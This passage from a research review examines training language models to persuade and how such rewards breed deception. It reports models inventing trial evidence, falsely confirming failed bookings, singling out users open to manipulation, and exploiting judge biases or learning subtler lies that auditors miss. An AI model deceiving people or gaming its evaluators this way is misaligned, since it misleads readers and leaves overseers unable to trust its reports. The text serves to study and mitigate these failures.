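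This is a weak test because the model hardly changed its behaviour. The confidence interval for the change in persuasion runs from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a gain of 0.3 points from 2.5 percentage points more falsehood. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of falsehood, 30 percentage points more would then add over 3 points.

The second piece of evidence uses all the conditions. For each study, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

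average attitude change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

Here c is how much more persuasive a false claim is than a true one made in its place. It was not significantly positive in any of the studies. Conditions with more claims usually had more inaccurate ones too, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the studies could have missed a modest advantage for false claims. Still, falsehood seems unlikely to explain most of the persuasive effect.

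If c is zero, though, a false claim earns as much as a true one, so training on attitude change rewards a model for adding claims even after it runs out of true ones. In the study, the most persuasive conditions had about 17 more claims per conversation than the average condition, and about a third of those extra claims were inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed the information strategy, it made over 25 claims, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. On those figures, roughly half of the extra claims it made with the information strategy were inaccurate.

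The reward should therefore produce more falsehood when less true material is available. A model arguing for a conspiracy theory has much less to work with than one arguing for free buses, which can draw on decades of transport research. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that an instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o less persuasive mainly when it argued for conspiracy theories. The courtroom is an extreme case, since the sender has to fill three long messages from a short list of evidence. Its inventions may also be a by-product, because the juror rewarded more evidence and the sender had no real evidence left. Testing this would require comparing messages with the same number of claims.

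### When an audience picks the winner

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a related reward. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

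This reward is based on which of two texts an audience prefers rather than on how much either text changes attitudes. An audience can prefer one pitch for a phone case without wanting the case any more than before. The reward is therefore closer to perceived persuasiveness than to the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Like their measure, it does not account for whether the message is true.

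GPT-4o checked 1,024 messages of each kind for several problems before and after training. The results below are for the version that also learned from comments.

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
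| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them only slightly. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can look large when the starting rate is low. Their 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Their abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different versions of the training. The election figures in the abstract also combine results from two models.

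Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, an increase much too large to be chance. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. But Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, even though its posts won more often than before.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, income and similar details instead of a life story. Misrepresentation still increased by an average of 18.0% in relative terms, and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiments give some evidence that competing for an audience makes models less honest, but the effect is much smaller and less consistent than in the courtroom.

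### Why simulated and human readers may reward different things

El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Some of what a model learns from simulated readers therefore works on people too. But they tested the Llama model whose misrepresentation had hardly changed, so the result doesn't show that people reward deception.

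El and Zou suggest that training on real people might produce less fabrication, because people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise what they know to be false. This is surely true of some inventions, such as surveillance video in a Victorian theft case, which few human jurors would accept. Human feedback is less likely to help with an invented statistic about bus passengers, which sounds like any other statistic. The regressions by Hackenburg and colleagues showed no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones, but people evidently didn't penalise false claims enough to make the least accurate conditions unpersuasive.

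Simulated readers may also respond more strongly than people do to how strong the evidence appears. Cheng and colleagues gave several models evidence from Old Bailey trials without telling them how to update their beliefs. The larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, changing their beliefs more when the evidence was stronger. A reader who follows Bayes' rule and trusts the source should become almost certain of guilt after reading about a signed confession. People often stay too close to their first opinion or resist a conclusion they dislike, so an invented confession would persuade them less.

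Models and people can also respond differently to style. In Chen and colleagues' study of an online forum, replies with words such as "certainly" were slightly more likely to persuade the people who had asked for counterarguments, but these words made no reliable difference to the models playing those people. Words such as "we" and "our" made the models harder to persuade and had no clear effect on people. A sender trained against these models would learn to avoid "we", which would not make it more persuasive to people.

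Simulated readers also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84% of the replies that had persuaded the original poster, but also about 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% and 27%. A sender would therefore get credit from Gemini for most replies that hadn't persuaded the poster, while GLM would reject most of those that had. In the courtroom game, models invented more when the juror was sceptical than when it was neutral, so making a simulated reader harder to persuade isn't necessarily a safeguard.

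Belief coercion may be especially effective on simulated readers. The juror has to report its belief as a single number, and a language model that has just read "over 90%" may tend to write a similar number. A person might be influenced in the same way, or might resent being told what to think. Nobody has tested the courtroom senders on people, so we don't know how much of their gain would carry over to human readers.

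### Persuading without being asked

A larger worry is that such training could make a model generally inclined to influence people, including those who only wanted information. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model starts persuading people without being told to. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate Anthropic's collection of arguments on uncontroversial subjects, after removing the 280 that Anthropic had written to be deceptive.

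The test covered 600 claims in six categories. A simulated user said they didn't believe a claim, and another language model judged whether the Qwen model's first reply contained an attempt to persuade them of it. The instructions didn't mention persuasion. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained an attempt.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
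| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control, for example by ignoring laws on AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial political claims | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

In one case, the user said that kidnapping and torturing someone was wrong. The original model agreed, but the trained model called the user's view "deeply troubling" and argued that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

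For comparison, Chang and colleagues also trained the model on openly malicious replies. It then tried to argue for plainly harmful acts 82% of the time, up from 0%, and for conspiracy theories 70% of the time, up from 23%. So training on harmless arguments increased attempts to argue for conspiracy theories nearly as much, but had a far smaller effect on attempts to argue for acts such as kidnapping. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as malice or flattery, without retraining it, made no consistent difference.

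These figures measure how often the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. They come from one small model, one collection of arguments and one training run, and no person checked the judge's verdicts. The high starting rates suggest that the judge rather readily classified text as arguing for the claim, or that the original model rather readily argued for it. Even so, the rise for conspiracy theories is too large to dismiss.

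What the model had learned is less clear. In the training examples, a user stated a claim and the model argued for it without being asked to be persuasive. The model may simply have learned to argue for whatever claim comes up. If each example had included an instruction to argue for the claim, the model might have done so only when instructed.

The training also did not reward changing anyone's mind. None of these experiments combines such a reward with a test in which nobody asks the model to persuade.

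| Study | What the training was based on | Told to persuade or promote something in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Belief change in a simulated juror | Yes |
| El and Zou | Choices by a simulated audience | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | Imitation of persuasive arguments | No |

The courtroom senders' habit of inventing facts carried over to house-selling and nutrition advice, where their instructions still told them to persuade someone. This shows a change in how they persuade, but not in when they do it. It is reasonable to suspect that a reward for belief change would affect both, since merely imitating arguments made the Qwen model more inclined to persuade. But every training example instructed the courtroom senders to seek a conviction, so they may have learned to behave this way only under such instructions. Running the 600-claim test on them before and after training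 would help settle the question and would require no human readers.

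## Ways to restrain the objective

A developer who wants a persuasive model that doesn't invent confessions can change either the score that training rewards or the model it starts from. Wei and colleagues tried both in their courtroom game, mostly against the stubborn juror, whose belief in guilt starts at 0.1.

### Instructions and clean examples

The simplest remedy is to tell the sender the rules. Wei and colleagues added definitions of the acceptable and misaligned strategies to its instructions and forbade the misaligned ones. They also gave some senders good examples to imitate. To produce these, they had a model argue 200 of the training trials and kept 614 transcripts in which the auditor, a language model that checks the text, found no misaligned strategies. Some senders imitated their own clean transcripts, and others imitated those of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

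| What the sender received | Misaligned strategies per trial, smaller sender | Misaligned strategies per trial, larger sender |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and its own clean transcripts | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts | −45.1% | −16.4% |

These reductions were measured before any training on belief change. Once that training began, the senders soon went back to misaligned strategies, which isn't surprising because the reward was the same as before. Those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat less misaligned than the rest.

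The rules can have little effect, as one transcript shows. Samuel Harvey, a horse-dealer, was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. Before its last message, the smaller sender listed the permitted strategies it would use and wrote that it would make no false claims. The message then described a letter dated 1 November, "just one week before the assault", and claimed that someone had checked it against estate records. Neither the date nor the check appears in the evidence, and 1 November was two days before the assault.

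### Putting a price on misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues next changed the score. Leaving out the small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

The auditor gives each of the 11 strategies a 1 if it appears anywhere in the transcript and a 0 if it doesn't. Here is how some hypothetical transcripts would score with a juror who starts at 0.1.

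| Transcript | Final belief | Belief change | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One invented confession | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| An invented confession and five other inventions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| An invented confession, and telling the juror what to believe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The invented confession still scores higher than the honest case. Inventing evidence raises the score whenever it increases the juror's belief by more than 0.3, and inventions after the first add no further penalty.

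Even so, the penalty did a lot. The table gives the changes after 200 steps of training with it.

| Starting model | Misaligned strategies (smaller, larger sender) | Belief shift (smaller, larger sender) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the rules only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Also imitated GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The senders gained less persuasiveness than when belief change was the only reward, which had increased their average shift by about 76% and 132% in half as many steps. A better starting model narrowed this gap and also made the senders cleaner. Imitating their own clean transcripts gave the senders little lasting advantage, so examples free of lies probably weren't enough. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen arguments that a sender already produces at least sometimes, and GPT-5.4-mini presumably supplied better honest ones. The general pattern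 also held for a 14-billion-parameter sender, with a different model as the juror, and in the house-selling and nutrition conversations.

After training with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the smaller sender argued the case of the sailor's stolen clothes again. This time it relied on the clothes under the bed, the defendants' denials and Gutteridge's remark on arrest, and cited no handwritten confession or surveillance video. Two messages moved the juror from 0.1 to 0.82. But neither mentioned Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself, which complicates the case against Gutteridge. The penalty doesn't apply to leaving out inconvenient evidence, because that isn't one of the 11 misaligned strategies.

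Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's belief. Distortive ones, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence, were harder to remove. The worked example suggests a reason, though Wei and colleagues didn't test it. An invented confession may well add more than 0.3 to the juror's belief, enough to outweigh the penalty, while telling the juror that guilt is over 90% likely probably adds less. The number of strategies per trial also doesn't measure how many inventions remain, because a trial with six inventions counts the same as a trial with one.

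Wei and colleagues trained senders to recognise inventions, using 1,924 examples alongside the usual reward. Half the examples were true (real evidence and paraphrases of it) and half were false (earlier inventions and real evidence with one detail changed). This training barely changed how the senders argued, whereas senders trained with the penalty behaved better without becoming much better at spotting inventions. How senders are rewarded therefore seems to affect their behaviour more than how well they can recognise inventions.

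A developer could penalize every invention, since the auditor already lists them, or raise the penalty. With a penalty of 0.9, no misaligned strategy could produce a net gain, because a juror who starts at 0.1 can't move further than that. But honest transcripts would then lose a lot when the auditor made a mistake. One that took the juror to 0.5 would score −0.5 if the auditor wrongly flagged one strategy, which is worse than saying nothing.

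### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A developer can measure whether the reader ends up closer to the truth instead of listing forbidden strategies. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called *belief misalignment*. This is the distance between a listener's beliefs and the facts after a conversation, minus the distance before it, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

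Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's only message raises this to 90%, the score is 0.4, and if the message lowers it to 10%, the score is −0.4. A misleading hint scores the same as a lie if it has the same effect. Saying nothing about the garage leaves the buyer at 50% and scores zero, so this measure doesn't penalize silence either.

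Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at .79, compared with .58 to .74 for four other measures. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to sell houses while keeping belief misalignment low.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, tuned by its developer to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
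| Llama 8B before that tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last seller had 77.6% less belief misalignment than the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of performance, but success fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations cut misalignment by about half with almost no loss of performance, which may make it the better choice for someone selling a house. All the buyers were language models, so the results don't show how much less the trained seller would mislead a person.

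Distance from the truth works well as a measure when the speaker knows the facts, as the seller does, but less well when the speaker is unsure, because it then rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model has good grounds for thinking that free buses are 60% likely to cut traffic in a town, and the reader starts at 50%.

| What the text claims | Reader's belief afterwards | Belief change | Expected distance from the truth | Expected log score |
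|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| A fall in traffic is 60% likely | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| A fall in traffic is almost certain | 0.95 | +0.45 | 0.41 | −1.23 |

A smaller distance is better, so the exaggerated text scores best on distance as well as on belief change. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. The honest text gets the best log score, because a reader who is 95% sure scores very badly in the 40% of cases where traffic doesn't fall. The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the true probability.

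Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used the log score as a reward. To teach a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to express doubt, they first had it answer each request many times. Another model summarised the answers, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the answers named one band and 5% another, the summary would include those figures. They fine-tuned the Llama model on these summaries and then had it write paragraphs. A reader used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the log score of that forecast.

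The forecasts became much better calibrated, so answers given a 60% chance were right closer to 60% of the time. Accuracy was about the same as for models the researchers had fine-tuned to be factual. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, and it held for both human and simulated readers.

This target doesn't reward persuasion for its own sake, since a text that changes nobody's mind scores well if readers were already right. It also requires questions with known answers. A developer could use it for the effect of free buses on traffic once the traffic has been counted, but not for whether the town should introduce them.

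### Judging how a text persuades

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, propose judging the means of persuasion. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. A person who is manipulated suffers a *process harm*, whatever they do afterwards. An *outcome harm* occurs if persuasion leads a person to believe or do something that is bad for them.

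The two harms can occur separately. For example, rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome if someone gives excellent reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harms partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer usually can't tell which will happen, but can read the text. El-Sayed and colleagues also think that people agree more that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful, and that manipulated people tend to make worse decisions.

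One way to restrain the objective is to judge how a message persuades. The "process reward" in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* measures the simulated reader's belief after every turn, so a lie gets the same reward as a good reason if both have the same effect on that belief. El-Sayed and colleagues instead suggest training classifiers to recognise manipulative techniques and using them as reward models. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting groups against each other.

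Someone has to decide which techniques count as manipulative, and the lists differ. Wei and colleagues allow appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and creating a sense of shortage. Researchers at Google DeepMind count such appeals as manipulative, along with false urgency or scarcity. A sender could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Perhaps no list can settle this, because emotion is sometimes relevant. "Your neighbour can't afford the fare to the hospital" may make a reader feel guilty, but if it's true, it is also a reason for free buses.

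### Measuring means and effects in people

The DeepMind list comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which measured manipulation and its effects in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, or read cards that favoured one side. They rated their view on a 0–100 scale before and after, and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

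The model had the same hidden goal in two conditions. In the first, it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the second, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques and found at least one in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

More than tripling the amount of manipulation made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions on policy. In finance, it strengthened the views of more people who already leaned the model's way, but didn't change more minds or lead more people to invest. In health, it changed more minds. Each condition had about 1,100 people per topic, so the studies could have missed small differences.

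If the result for policy holds up, a developer could penalise these eight techniques without losing much persuasion. The result probably doesn't carry over to the courtroom, because inventing facts, which worked so well on the juror, isn't one of the eight.

Readers moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These correlations are exploratory, and the causation may be reversed, since a model might appeal to guilt because a reader isn't changing their mind. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that measuring the means of persuasion can't replace measuring its effect, or vice versa, so developers need to measure both. The effects also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so testing in one country may not be enough.

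### Argument quality as a gate or as the target

An argument-quality standard can restrain the objective by adding marks to the measured effect, by setting a test that a text must pass before its effect counts, or by replacing the effect altogether. Suppose an assessor marks the argument quality of three texts about free buses from 1 to 5, and experiments have measured the texts' effects.

| Text | Quality | Effect | Effect + quality | Effect + 2 × quality | Effect, if quality is at least 3 |
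|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced passenger counts, discusses cost | 5 | 6 | 11 | **16** | 6 |
| Sourced passenger counts, ignores cost | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 | **9** |
| Invented doubling of passengers | 1 | **12** | **13** | 14 | 0 |

Adding marks works only if the developer chooses the right number of points per mark. At one point per mark, the invented doubling still scores highest, just as the invented confession did under the courtroom penalty. The gate excludes it no matter how many readers it sways. Wei and colleagues also use a gate when they define aligned persuasion as the largest belief change among transcripts that reach a minimum level of alignment, although their penalty lets a larger belief change make up for lower alignment.

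Among texts that pass the gate, only the effect counts, so training still favours the one that ignores the cost of the scheme over the more careful one. If every attempt at a case fails the gate, they all score zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Clean examples would help by making it more likely that some early attempts pass.

If developers reward only the quality of the argument, the highest reward goes to the best argument, and they don't need readers to calculate it. The loss of persuasion might be modest, since O'Keefe found that following good practice in argument usually made messages slightly more persuasive. The loss would be larger for positions with little evidence behind them, such as the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied, but most developers should be willing to accept that. The reward would also have to measure cogency rather than overall quality,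 since ratings of overall quality partly reflect persuasiveness.

### When the model learns to fool the judge

All of these remedies except the accuracy rewards depend on someone, usually another language model, judging the text, and a model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of improving. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

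judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise

Training can raise the score by exploiting the judge's biases. If a judge gives higher scores to text that contains assurances, a model can add "every figure here comes from an official source" without checking any of the figures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. This danger is probably greatest when only argument quality is rewarded.

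A penalty for lying can also make manipulation harder to detect. The expected penalty for a lie is the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the judge catches it. If the full penalty is 0.3, a blatant lie that adds 0.25 to the juror's belief and is always caught has a net reward of −0.05. A subtle lie that adds only 0.15 but is caught one time in three has a net reward of 0.05. Training would therefore replace blatant lies with subtle ones, and the judge would catch fewer lies, which would look like an improvement.

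In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on the approval of simulated users. This reward differs from one for changing beliefs but gives a similar incentive. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, and to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were open to such manipulation, it learned to identify them and treat the others properly.

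The researchers then used language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's results on safety tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have been misled.

The courtroom results could have the same weakness, since the auditor that set the penalties also counted the strategies afterwards. A check by students provides some evidence against this. They mostly agreed with the auditor on 30 transcripts, including some from senders partway through training with the penalty, but 30 is too few to rule out the occasional clever lie. The auditor was also able to compare every claim with a list of the evidence, and nobody has such a list for a topic like free buses.

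One reply to the objection is that an imperfect judge can still be useful if the developer makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested this with models that answered medical and science questions. A judge scored the answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger judge not used in training showed that the models were learning to raise their scores from the first judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step worked best against this and barely lowered the models' scores on the full list. This should help when a model exploits a particular criterion, but less when the judge has a bias that affects all of them, such as scoring long answers higher.

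Developers can also look for weaknesses before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the list of criteria at this stage, and the rule that added no penalty for inventions after the first is the kind of defect worth finding early. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to predict whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. The method was tested on an artificial task, programming and school mathematics, so it is unknown whether it works for open-ended persuasion.

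El-Sayed and colleagues point out that human judges may not notice manipulation, and may even rate it highly when it takes the form of flattery. They suggest giving judges AI assistants that flag suspicious passages, though a model could learn to manipulate in ways the assistants miss too.

Experiments on readers can provide another check that doesn't rely on the judge's verdicts. If the model stops using the flagged strategies under a penalty but persuades people as much as before, it may have learned either to argue honestly or to tell lies the judge misses. Human fact-checkers could investigate by starting with the conversations that changed readers' attitudes most and in which the judge found nothing wrong.
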